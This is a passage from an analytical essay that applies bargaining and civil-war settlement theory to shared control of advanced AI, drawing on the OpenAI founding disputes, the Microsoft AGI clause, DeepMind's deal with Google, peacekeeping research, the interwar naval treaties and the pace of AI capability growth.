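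On 13 September, Musk offered something closer to what his co-founders wanted. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, and his influence would fall to 25%.

However, each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four could therefore have kept the board at seven, where they had a majority, for as long as they liked. The other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would only have preserved Musk's majority. So the plan to dilute his control depended on his continuing to want it. (Musk may not have noticed. He wrote that he was "super tired", and that in his experience a single board vote almost never decides anything important.)

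Brockman and Sutskever refused a week later, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They feared Musk would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". As in Fearon's model, a sincere promise wasn't enough. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would be much more important than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In the running example's terms, their disagreement payoff was going to fall, making them the declining party and Musk the rising one.

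They offered to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, so they weren't holding out for a larger share. Altman also had doubts about control. An email quoted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* shows that he was open to Musk having control up to a certain milestone but didn't think any one person should control the first AGI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman testified at the 2026 trial that he had asked what would happen to control if Musk died, and that Musk had replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Even complete trust in Musk would not have settled the matter, because his successors would not have made the promise.

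Musk had the opposite fear, of a learning race in which his money paid for know-how that the engineers could take elsewhere. Nine minutes after receiving "Honest Thoughts", he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Two days later, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue as a nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't go off and do something else.

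Such a guarantee is hard to make binding. California, where OpenAI is based, voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, and courts can't compel researchers to do good work. A contract could have bound Musk more easily, for example by removing one or two of his directors on a fixed date. Zilis's note had included a request for roughly this, but nobody seems to have drafted it before the talks collapsed.

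### Was it really about commitment?

Money pushed the founders towards a deal. They were negotiating because they needed billions, and Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the prospect of financial returns had made them pay too little attention to control. Personality probably did more to prevent a deal. Musk lost patience within minutes both times the others asked for limits on his control, and OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk was a poor fit for the company and that staff disliked his "hardcore" approach. Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment.

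Musk gave a different account of the talks, testifying that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also said he had accepted a for-profit arm only if its profits were limited, and that it would have ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out". His lawyers relied on extracts from Brockman's private journal, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes as selectively quoted.

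The commitment problem fits the others' refusal better than the alternative explanations do. They gave it as their reason in a private email at the time, when they still hoped to keep Musk as a partner. But their motive differed partly from A's in the running example, because they feared an "AGI dictatorship" that would harm everyone, and no payment to them would have made up for that.

Musk's departure fits the theory poorly. After the talks failed, he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left the board. That December he put its chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." He seems to have left because he doubted OpenAI's prospects rather than because he expected it to become too strong.

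Brockman and Sutskever may also have underestimated how much power people get from being able to leave, at least when a company hasn't reached AGI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. But the threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and a company with enough money and chips was ready to hire them.

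### The lawsuit

Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the jurors decided that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. So the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

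Musk announced an appeal, but the rest of the case was still open, so he first needed the judge to make the result on these claims final. By August 2026 she hadn't done so and he hadn't filed the appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. The judge had expressed doubts about the competition claims because competition in AI is so fierce. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that she had appointed a retired judge to try to settle the whole dispute.

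A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies is due to go to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). OpenAI is now the only defendant, because Apple settled in September.

A deadline for filing a lawsuit shifts power on a date both sides can roughly work out in advance. Powell's model suggests that a partner with a good claim should use it before it expires. But Musk had little reason to sue while he expected OpenAI to fail, so his low opinion of it may have delayed the conflict until he had lost his strongest leverage.

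### A contract that AGI would have ended

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later, in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. OpenAI's nonprofit board worried about a commercial partner controlling AGI, as the founders had worried about Musk, so the contract covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board alone would decide when the company had built it.

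In 2019 this clause protected OpenAI, the weaker partner, which had few other ways to pay for its computing. As OpenAI's power grew, the clause became a threat to Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology by announcing that AGI had arrived.

Such a clause works by changing what a partner could win in court. In the running example, suppose A holds half of the shared AI, and a declaration by B would leave A with no claim a court would uphold. If B can make the declaration at will next period, A gets at most 1 by waiting and 9 by breaking the agreement now.

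An independent panel would stop B from falsely declaring AGI, but A might still leave. If there is a 1% chance each period that AGI arrives and ends A's rights, A's half is worth 8.4, less than the 9 it would get by leaving. A would stay only if that chance were below about 0.6%, or if B gave it a larger share in the meantime. So partners who expect AGI fairly soon need to agree on what happens after it arrives, as well as on who announces it.

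OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract in October 2025 as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. They changed the terms again in April 2026.

| | Original clause | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | No longer matters for the payments |
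| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Cover only technology short of AGI | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, with a cap on the total |

The October revision also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which raised its disagreement payoff. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, and a declaration of AGI could not cancel that stake. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depended on the panel, and would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The two companies didn't say who would choose the panel's experts.

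In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this as the end of the AGI clause. Fixed dates have replaced AGI, an event that one partner could hasten or announce and the other would have had strong reason to dispute.

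Microsoft and OpenAI stayed partners while power shifted between them. OpenAI's outside options had improved greatly by 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it, and OpenAI planned to use a large amount of computing power from Amazon's chips. Microsoft complained about parts of the Amazon deal but didn't sue, and in April it gave up its exclusive licence. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. This looks like the peaceful series of concessions in Fearon's model, except that here a court could enforce each new deal.

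Money explains the timing better than the commitment account does. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025, and it needed money and chips from other cloud companies in 2026. The commitment account better explains why both partners would want to remove the AGI trigger, although companies would also want to avoid arguing over a word that nobody can define. Their announcements list "greater predictability" as a benefit, which fits either motive. The April terms came out the week Musk's trial opened and removed an exclusive licence that he and xAI attack as anticompetitive, but nothing public shows that the lawsuit caused the change.

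The nonprofit gave up a safeguard for this stability. The original clause was meant to keep AGI out of a commercial partner's hands, but Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI before then.

### DeepMind inside Google

Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they too feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an AGI dictatorship. Meanwhile, Hassabis and his co-founders were trying to keep control of AGI away from Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the agreements between them, so this case relies on journalists' reports.

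As a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, the founders obtained a promise that Google would set up an ethics board. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement gave this board ultimate control over any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never announced the board's members. The founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, such as one that nonprofits use. In May 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

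Google was the rising party. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook also wanted the company. Afterwards Google owned the shares and the computers, and the founders' main remaining threat was to leave, which would have been expensive. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes a 2018 email to Musk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million before computing, against profits of about $20 billion at Google's parent company. Google could easily cover those costs, but few other backers could have.

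The commitment account explains why the ethics board offered little protection, since nobody outside Google could enforce the promise. It explains the founders' behaviour less well, because they didn't break away as their power slipped. Hassabis stayed, and in 2023 he became head of a larger unit that combined DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory. Money seems to explain this better. The founders needed Google's computers more than independence, and Google had little reason to give up control of something it had already bought. If the founders wanted a legal structure that Google couldn't refuse later, they needed to insist on it before they sold.

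## What has reassured the weaker side after civil wars?

Rebels who negotiate peace face a harsher version of the problem DeepMind's founders faced. They have the most bargaining power while they have an army, but a settlement normally requires them to give it up. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with only 20% of civil wars.

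### Peace without an army

Walter's explanation starts from what each side keeps after signing. Two states that end a war keep their own armies. They can fortify the border, watch each other's troops and find allies, so if one cheats, the other is roughly as safe as it was before the truce. A government and its rebels must share one country, and usually one army. Once the rebels have disbanded their units, they can neither punish a breach nor survive an attack, so both sides may prefer to go on fighting even if they sincerely want peace.

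Agreeing on terms seems easier. The enemies held formal talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars that Walter studied, and all but one of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire.

Walter doubts that the two sides can disarm in stages without outside help. However many stages there are, at some point one side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy need only wait for that point. Even a 5% risk of a massacre may be too high. The new police and courts that should protect everyone are untested and full of people who were recently fighting each other.

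In the running example, moving in stages does help. Suppose the agreement requires A to move its engineers and chips into a joint organisation where B has more influence, and that this will raise B's chance of winning a break from 50% to 70%. As before, A would rather break the agreement now and get 9 than accept that rise all at once. Moving in two equal steps is worth up to 8.63 to A and moving in three is worth up to 9.20, so A would agree to three. But suppose a fourth step would leave A with no chance of winning a break. Before that step, A could get 5.4 by breaking the agreement and at most 2.9 by continuing, so it would refuse to continue.

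### The government that recovers

Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, doubts that disarmament has to be the obstacle to peace. He asks in a footnote why the rebels couldn't keep their guns and promise not to use them. In his model, the obstacle is that the government's weakness is temporary. An economic collapse, a coup or the loss of foreign aid gives rebels a chance to start a war. The government would willingly grant their region autonomy in exchange for peace, but the rebels expect it to take the autonomy back when it recovers.

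No peaceful deal can last if δV_G + V_R is greater than 1/(1 − δ), the value of controlling the region forever. V_G is what a strong government expects if it shares nothing and fights whenever the rebels rise, and V_R is what the rebels expect from fighting while the government is weak. When the inequality holds, the two claims add up to more than there is to share, as in Powell's condition.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.95, so the region is worth 20. In each peaceful period there is a 10% chance that the government weakens. In each period of war, the rebels have a 5% chance of winning and the government has a 15% chance. Each side also earns 0.2 from the region per period while it fights. The two claims add up to 19.4, so an autonomy deal can hold. If smuggling raises the rebels' wartime income to 0.3, the claims add up to 20.1 and no deal can hold. The rebels then need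 a better offer to stop fighting, and a larger concession gives the government more to gain by taking it back.

Fearon's data on 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 fit this. He estimates a median length of 28 years for the 17 wars in which rebels funded themselves with contraband such as cocaine or diamonds, and 6 years for the others. In 21 wars, a minority fought in its home region against settlers from the dominant ethnic group or against state control of local resources. These wars had a median length of 23 years, compared with about 6 for the rest. After he adjusted for other factors, contraband wars still lasted about 2.6 times as long and home-region wars about 3.1 times as long. But Fearon found these patterns by sorting the wars by length and looking for what the long ones shared, so the same data can't also test them. He regrets not having set some cases aside for a test.

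For a shared AI, the equivalent of contraband is income that a partner can earn during a dispute, for instance by selling access to its own copy of the model. A principal may also be temporarily weak. If it needs its partner's chips this year, it may offer a veto over retraining that it will want to cancel once it has chips of its own.

### Six guarantees, six settlements

Walter argues that an outsider can make peace possible by protecting both sides while they disarm. She counted anything from a formal public promise to a force of at least 10,000 soldiers as a guarantee.

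| | Lasting settlement | Decisive victory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No formal talks | 0 | 24 |

If guarantees made no difference, a split this lopsided among the 17 wars with talks would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her argument fairly well, because the sides there had no organised armies to disband. The outcome had almost nothing to do with ethnic divisions or with whether the stakes were easy to divide, and a mediator's presence made little difference.

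Six cases is a small sample, though, and Walter's coding favours her theory. She counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so a large force that failed to bring peace was unlikely to count as evidence against it. She also counted the Arab force that entered Lebanon in 1976 as a success, although most historians date that war from 1975 to 1990.

Outsiders may also offer guarantees mainly where peace is likely anyway. Walter answers this objection with cases in which the enemies had agreed on terms but the guarantor never came. Uganda's accord of December 1985 created a joint army and shared out its leadership. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and neither side carried out the terms. In Chad, a government of national unity took office in November 1979 without the African force meant to protect it, and broke down by March. These cases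 show that agreeing on terms wasn't enough, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they could see that the deal was doomed. As late as 2017, Dwyer's *Window for Peace* could find no systematic study of how such guarantees come about.

Research on peacekeeping answers this objection better. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, where war is more likely to resume, so a simple comparison would understate their effect. After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, she estimated that they cut the risk of another war by more than half. Small missions that both sides had accepted often did as well as large ones with authority to use force. Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna (2021) reviewed the later research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and found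 a large, consistent benefit. The economist Dominic Rohner concludes in his review that peacekeeping can play a key role, provided security guarantees, power-sharing and trust-building measures are well coordinated. He thinks it is much harder to show that mediation causes peace.

The success of small missions suggests that peacekeepers do more than threaten force. They can tell each side what the other is doing, and they make an attack politically damaging. But a lightly armed mission does not protect against a side that has decided to attack. Rwanda's government and rebels signed a detailed power-sharing agreement in 1993, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 troops. When the genocide began in April 1994, the UN withdrew most of them.

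### Peace without a guarantor

Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, estimates that perhaps a third of civil wars end in a settlement, not all of them with an outside guarantee. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* uses that region's settlements to question whether forceful guarantees are necessary. The settlements in El Salvador in 1992 and Guatemala in 1996 had United Nations observers rather than large armies. In Northern Ireland, the IRA finished giving up its weapons only in 2005, seven years after the peace agreement, and an independent commission monitored the process.

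Fearon's 2007 model explains how this could happen. The government doesn't know whether the rebels are strong enough to survive indefinitely, and it can't promise to keep its offers open. Suppose the region is worth 1 per period and rebels of either type earn 0.3 per period while they fight. Strong rebels always survive a period of fighting, and weak ones survive 90% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, weak rebels would reveal their weakness only for a payment of at least 1.31, because the government would cut their terms as soon as they accepted. That is more than the whole region yields in a period. Strong rebels would also take any payment above 0.3 and then go back to war. So the government makes no serious offer and keeps fighting. The longer the rebels last, the more likely they are to be strong, and eventually the government offers terms that either type would accept.

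When the government believes that the rebels could return to war and survive, the peace is self-enforcing, and the rebels' own strength reassures them. A principal that could rebuild the AI alone would be in a similar position, and might have to show that it could do so before its partner took its demands seriously.

### Offices, territory and soldiers

Even reliable outside guarantors eventually leave. Commonwealth troops protected the rebels in Zimbabwe while they assembled after the 1979 settlement, and left the following year. By 1983 the new government's soldiers were killing thousands of civilians in the home region of its former rebel ally. Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002), which covers civil wars up to 1992, therefore pairs security guarantees during disarmament with guaranteed power-sharing in the first post-war government.

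*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) examined the 38 civil wars between 1945 and 1998 that ended through negotiation. It distinguished four forms of power-sharing: political (dividing offices), military (dividing command of the army), territorial (giving regions autonomy) and economic (dividing resources the state controls). The more of these forms an agreement included, the longer peace tended to last.

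*Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019) reviews the studies that followed. Hoddie and Hartzell tested the four forms of power-sharing separately in 2005 and found a statistically significant effect for the military and territorial forms, but not for the political and economic ones. Several later studies agree, and one found no benefit from sharing cabinet posts or civil service jobs. Programmes to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life also seem to help. But *Fostering Peace After Civil War* (Mattes and Savun, 2009), which used agreements from 1945 to 2005, identified political power-sharing as the most promising way to reduce fear.

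Some of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. According to *Power Sharing and Peace Building*, Fearon and David Laitin counted only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, far fewer than Hartzell and Hoddie. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three could change the result. The evidence for sharing command of the army is probably the most reliable, since several studies agree on it and fighters themselves asked for it. During the Zimbabwe talks, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather have the rebels control the army and his opponent hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

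Mattes and Savun also found that another war is less likely when a settlement makes fighting more costly, for example by separating the two armies. This supports Fortna's earlier work on 48 ceasefires between states. Kane reports that she found peace lasted longer when agreements raised the cost of attacking, spelled out what counted as a breach, kept troops apart or helped contain accidents. In a later article, *Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (2010), Mattes and Savun add that uncertainty about the other side's strength can outlast the war and cause the peace to break down.

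### Frozen or unfinished deals

Critics doubt that power-sharing keeps the peace. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, find that how a war ended influences whether a country adopts power-sharing, and that power-sharing doesn't prevent another war. But governments may concede power mainly to the groups they fear most. Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig account for this in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), and conclude that sharing power with ethnic groups makes civil war less likely.

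Power-sharing can also entrench the old factions. Bosnia's constitution of 1995 reserves its three-member presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminates against everyone else. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, compares power-sharing with "power-dividing", which spreads decisions over separate institutions that no faction owns. Two owners who each held a fixed half of a shared AI would have similar trouble admitting a third. Instead of each taking half of everything, they could give training, testing and security to separate organisations, each with its own staff and rules.

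Many agreements are never fully carried out. Kane cites a study of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, of which only 58% ended the violence for at least five years. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) found that, among 16 agreements to share military power, peace was significantly more likely to last when the parties carried out those terms completely. Some of this link may run the other way, since parties that are getting on well find it easier to merge their armies. *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) argues that provisions that place a heavy burden on the government shorten an agreement's life, because the government has more reason to abandon them. The terms that would most reassure the weaker side may therefore be the most likely to lapse.

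Flexible terms don't seem to solve the commitment problem. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* finds more violations of ceasefires with more flexible clauses. Its explanation is that flexibility suits parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly, whereas fighters may expect only one chance to win. Frequent renegotiation could help partners in a shared AI when small advantages grow quickly, but a partner that expects a decisive lead could use it to get out of its promises.

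### A weaker partner's protection

In the running example, a guarantor's reliability and A's own strength can substitute for each other. Suppose A and B split the AI evenly today and have agreed to keep doing so, but power will shift to B next period. If the guarantor enforces the agreement, A's half will then be worth 10. If it doesn't, B dictates terms and A gets only its disagreement payoff. A could instead break the agreement now and get 9.

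| What A has kept | A's payoff if the guarantor does nothing | How likely the guarantor must be to act for A to stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough for a 40% chance of winning a break | 7.2 | 62% |
| Enough for a 30% chance | 5.4 | 77% |
| Nothing | 0 | 89% |

Walter noticed this pattern in her cases. The guarantee behind Sudan's 1972 settlement was little more than a promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, but the south got its own government and tax revenue, and half of the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement created only a small coalition cabinet, but the United States had 14,000 troops there to keep the peace. Sudan's later history also supports Fearon's argument. Haile Selassie lost his throne in 1974. In 1983, Sudan's government broke up the southern region and the war resumed.

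If A can rely on the guarantor only about 60% of the time, it should keep more than a 40% chance. It could do this by keeping its own chips, a team able to train a model, and the right to recall engineers it has lent to the project. Zimbabwe's settlement gave both sides similar protection. The rebels assembled at camps near the borders so that they could escape if the army attacked, while white settlers kept control of the air force and could keep British citizenship. An engineer's standing job offer elsewhere is similar insurance.

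A copy of the weights needs more care, because a copy that A can use at any time makes it easy for A to leave the agreement. It is better to deposit a recent copy with a third party who releases it to A only if B breaks the agreement. This protects A without making it easier for A to leave.

In a shared AI, sharing command would mean sharing control of the teams that can stop a breach, namely those that manage access to the data centre, guard the weights, approve training runs and test the results. Both principals should have staff in each of these teams, and no run should start without approval from both. Board seats are more like cabinet posts, and B could ignore the board if it alone controlled the machines.

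Staged disarmament would mean that A gives up its independence one piece at a time, starting with what it can most easily take back. It could lend engineers first and move its computing later, after B had opened its own training records to inspection. Closing A's own training programme would come last, if at all. Walter's threshold suggests that an agreement should never require that step unless A has a guarantor that it trusts almost completely. (Slowing the growth of the AI's capability is a different kind of staging, because it limits what B gains rather than what A gives up.)

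### Who could guarantee an agreement between the strongest?

According to Walter, a credible guarantor must have its own interest in upholding the agreement, be able to punish whichever side breaks it, and show its resolve in advance, for example by stationing troops where an attack would hit them.

A government can meet these conditions for two companies in its own country. Its courts can fine either company or order it to hand over a copy of the weights, and the law can require both to admit inspectors. The guarantee is weaker if the government depends on one of the companies for its military systems. It is also weaker if the companies come from different countries, since each government may favour its own company.

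No other state would be strong enough to enforce the rules of an American-led project such as "Intelsat for AGI" against the United States. The other members could still act together to make a breach less attractive. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips and memory that AI needs. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could promise to cut off a partner that broke the agreement. But a cut-off would slow work on the next model but not affect the existing one, and all three depend on the United States for their security. An American government that expected to gain a great deal from the AI might doubt their threat and break the agreement anyway.

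Supplier countries would be an even less convincing guarantor between the United States and China. The Netherlands already restricts sales of chip-making equipment to China, partly because Washington pressed it to, so Beijing would hardly regard it as neutral. International inspectors could report a breach but couldn't punish it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any penalty.

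The strongest powers also make poor guarantors of their own promises. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The other two sent Ukraine arms and money, but they had never promised to fight for it. Walter would have called this a weak guarantee, and Ukraine had given up the weapons that might have compensated for that weakness, though it had never fully controlled them.

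Two superpowers that shared an AI would at first be more like Walter's states than her rebels, because each would keep its army, its chips and its own engineers. An outside inspector would then help as a small peacekeeping mission does, by showing each side what the other was doing. They would need an outside enforcer only if sharing meant closing their separate AI programmes, or if the AI became so powerful that whoever controlled it could overcome the other's army. No state could fill that role, and whether the AI could depends on how well they can check what it has been trained to do.

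## Can gains in capability be slowed or spread so that the deal holds?

If nobody can enforce an agreement between the strongest parties, they could instead try to remove the reason for breaking it. Slowing B's gains may not be enough, because small gains add up and A can see them coming. Powell's condition seems to imply that any deal could survive if B gained slowly enough, but it depends only on how much B's disagreement payoff rises before the two can next renegotiate.

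### Four small steps

Suppose B's chance of winning a break rises from 50% to 70% in four equal steps, one per period, instead of all at once. A break still destroys a tenth of the AI's value.

| | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the AI's whole future | 20 | 100 |
| Bargaining surplus | 2 | 10 |
| Largest rise in B's disagreement payoff in a single step, after discounting | 0.41 | 4.0 |
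| Rise over all four steps, after discounting | 1.26 | 15.5 |
| A's payoff from breaking now | 9 | 45 |
| The most A can get by waiting | 9.74 | 39.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, spreading the rise saves a deal that would have failed if B had reached 70% in one jump. With a factor of 0.99, every step passes Powell's test, because 4.0 is well below the surplus of 10. Yet A gets 45 by breaking now and less than 40 by waiting, even if B gives A all of the AI's benefits for four periods. The test is wrong here because it relies on B settling next period for what it could secure at that moment, and B won't settle for that when it will soon be able to secure more.

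The political scientist Colin Krainin made the general point in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), which shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause wars. The condition looks n periods ahead instead of one. The deal fails if, for any n,

δⁿM_B(t+n) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

With n = 1, this is Powell's condition. With n = 4 and a discount factor of 0.99, B's later payoff of 63 is worth 60.5 today, which is 15.5 more than the 45 B could secure now. This exceeds 10, so the formula agrees with the table. The left side is already 11.8 at n = 3, so A would leave even if B were going to stop at 65%.

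A discount factor of 0.99 can mean that A is very patient, or only that the periods are short. So if B's rise comes from outside the bargain, splitting the same two years into more rounds of talks doesn't help, because what matters is how long the whole rise takes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the deal can hold only if a rise to 70% takes at least about two years and eight months. At 10% the minimum is about 16 months, and at 1% it is more than 13 years. A government that fears for its country's survival probably has a discount rate closer to 1% than a company does.

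Those figures assume that B gives A everything the AI yields in the meantime. If they split the yield evenly instead, B's rise has to take nearly 19 years at a 5% discount rate. Growth in the AI's value makes the deal harder to sustain. If that value grows each year as fast as A discounts the future, later payoffs are never worth less to A, and no rise is slow enough for the deal to hold.

### Why not trade some of the power away?

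B could also make its gain smaller. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do this more often. If a coming shift in power would cause a war that both sides want to avoid, the rising side could give up part of its future strength now, for instance by cancelling a weapons programme. In his model, two states bargain over both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war in the next period, and they never fight, however large the shift would otherwise have been.

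In the running example, B would have to stop at 64% instead of 70%, or at 53% if it will dictate all later terms. Either limit leaves B better off, with about 11 instead of 9.

Chadefaux's result holds only for resources that bring power and nothing else. A warship comes close to that. But an AI that finds flaws in software can protect a bank or rob one, and B can't give up the second ability and keep the first. He shows that when the same thing brings both benefits and power, war becomes possible again if the declining side is patient and the rising side is impatient, because the rising side won't sacrifice benefits today. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might fit this pattern, though he warns that nobody can observe a state's patience directly.

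Chadefaux adds that capability must be divisible into small enough pieces, as shares were in Fearon's model. If AI advances through occasional large jumps between models, B must choose between a concession too small to reassure A and one so large that it endangers B instead.

Other rivals are a further obstacle, because when B weakens itself to reassure A, it also weakens itself against C. With several rivals, B can lose more this way than by fighting A. An AI company that slows down to satisfy one partner falls behind its other competitors. In practice, this may well be the hardest of these obstacles.

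Knowledge is harder to give up than ships, because B can't unlearn a training method. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, since skill and morale win wars only in combination with material things. The same is roughly true of AI, because engineers need chips. B could also teach A the method or give A a copy of each new model, which would spread the gain without weakening B against C. Since a copy would also make it easier for A to leave, B would want to share the benefits generously as well.

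Finally, A has to be able to see the concession. Anyone can see a ship being scrapped, but A can't watch B abandon an experiment, so it will go on suspecting hidden work.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

Rival naval powers made a trade of this kind after the First World War. Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had the larger economy and had announced that its fleet would be second to none. Japan was building quickly too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, which then dominated war at sea. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each have 175,000. Chadefaux recounts that the United States, the rising power, made a large sacrifice by destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

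Japan wanted 70% of the American total but accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's telegrams telling its delegates how far they could give way.

The capital-ship limits held for 14 years. A battleship takes about three years to build in a yard that foreign attachés can visit, so cheating on numbers was difficult. Competition moved to cruisers, whose number the treaty didn't limit, so the powers signed another treaty in London in 1930 to cap those. Right-wing politicians and officers in Japan regarded the London terms as treason, and later that year a nationalist shot and gravely wounded Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had accepted them. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed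 at the end of 1936.

Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the permitted size, in 1937. It entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. That gave the United States and Britain time to respond, though they could have used it better.

### How long would a partner have to notice?

AI moves much faster than shipbuilding. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at about four months, as did Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At that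 rate, partners who renegotiate once a year would find that the best models could handle tasks about eight times as long as at the previous negotiation.

The pace may have increased since. In November 2026, METR reported on a review in which Anthropic opened its internal data and let researchers interview staff. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate covers one company and doesn't translate directly into a new doubling time.

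Nobody knows how such measurements relate to the odds of winning if the agreement breaks down, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose A and B share the AI evenly, which is worth 10 to each, and have agreed on a pace that keeps their power equal. B secretly speeds up, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% over a year at a steady rate. If A breaks the agreement while B's chance is still below about 56%, B gets less than 10 and has gained nothing by cheating. B passes that point after a little more than three months, so A has to notice the breach, confirm it and act before then. If AI were advancing half as fast, and B's breach took two years to have the same effect, A would have nearly seven months.

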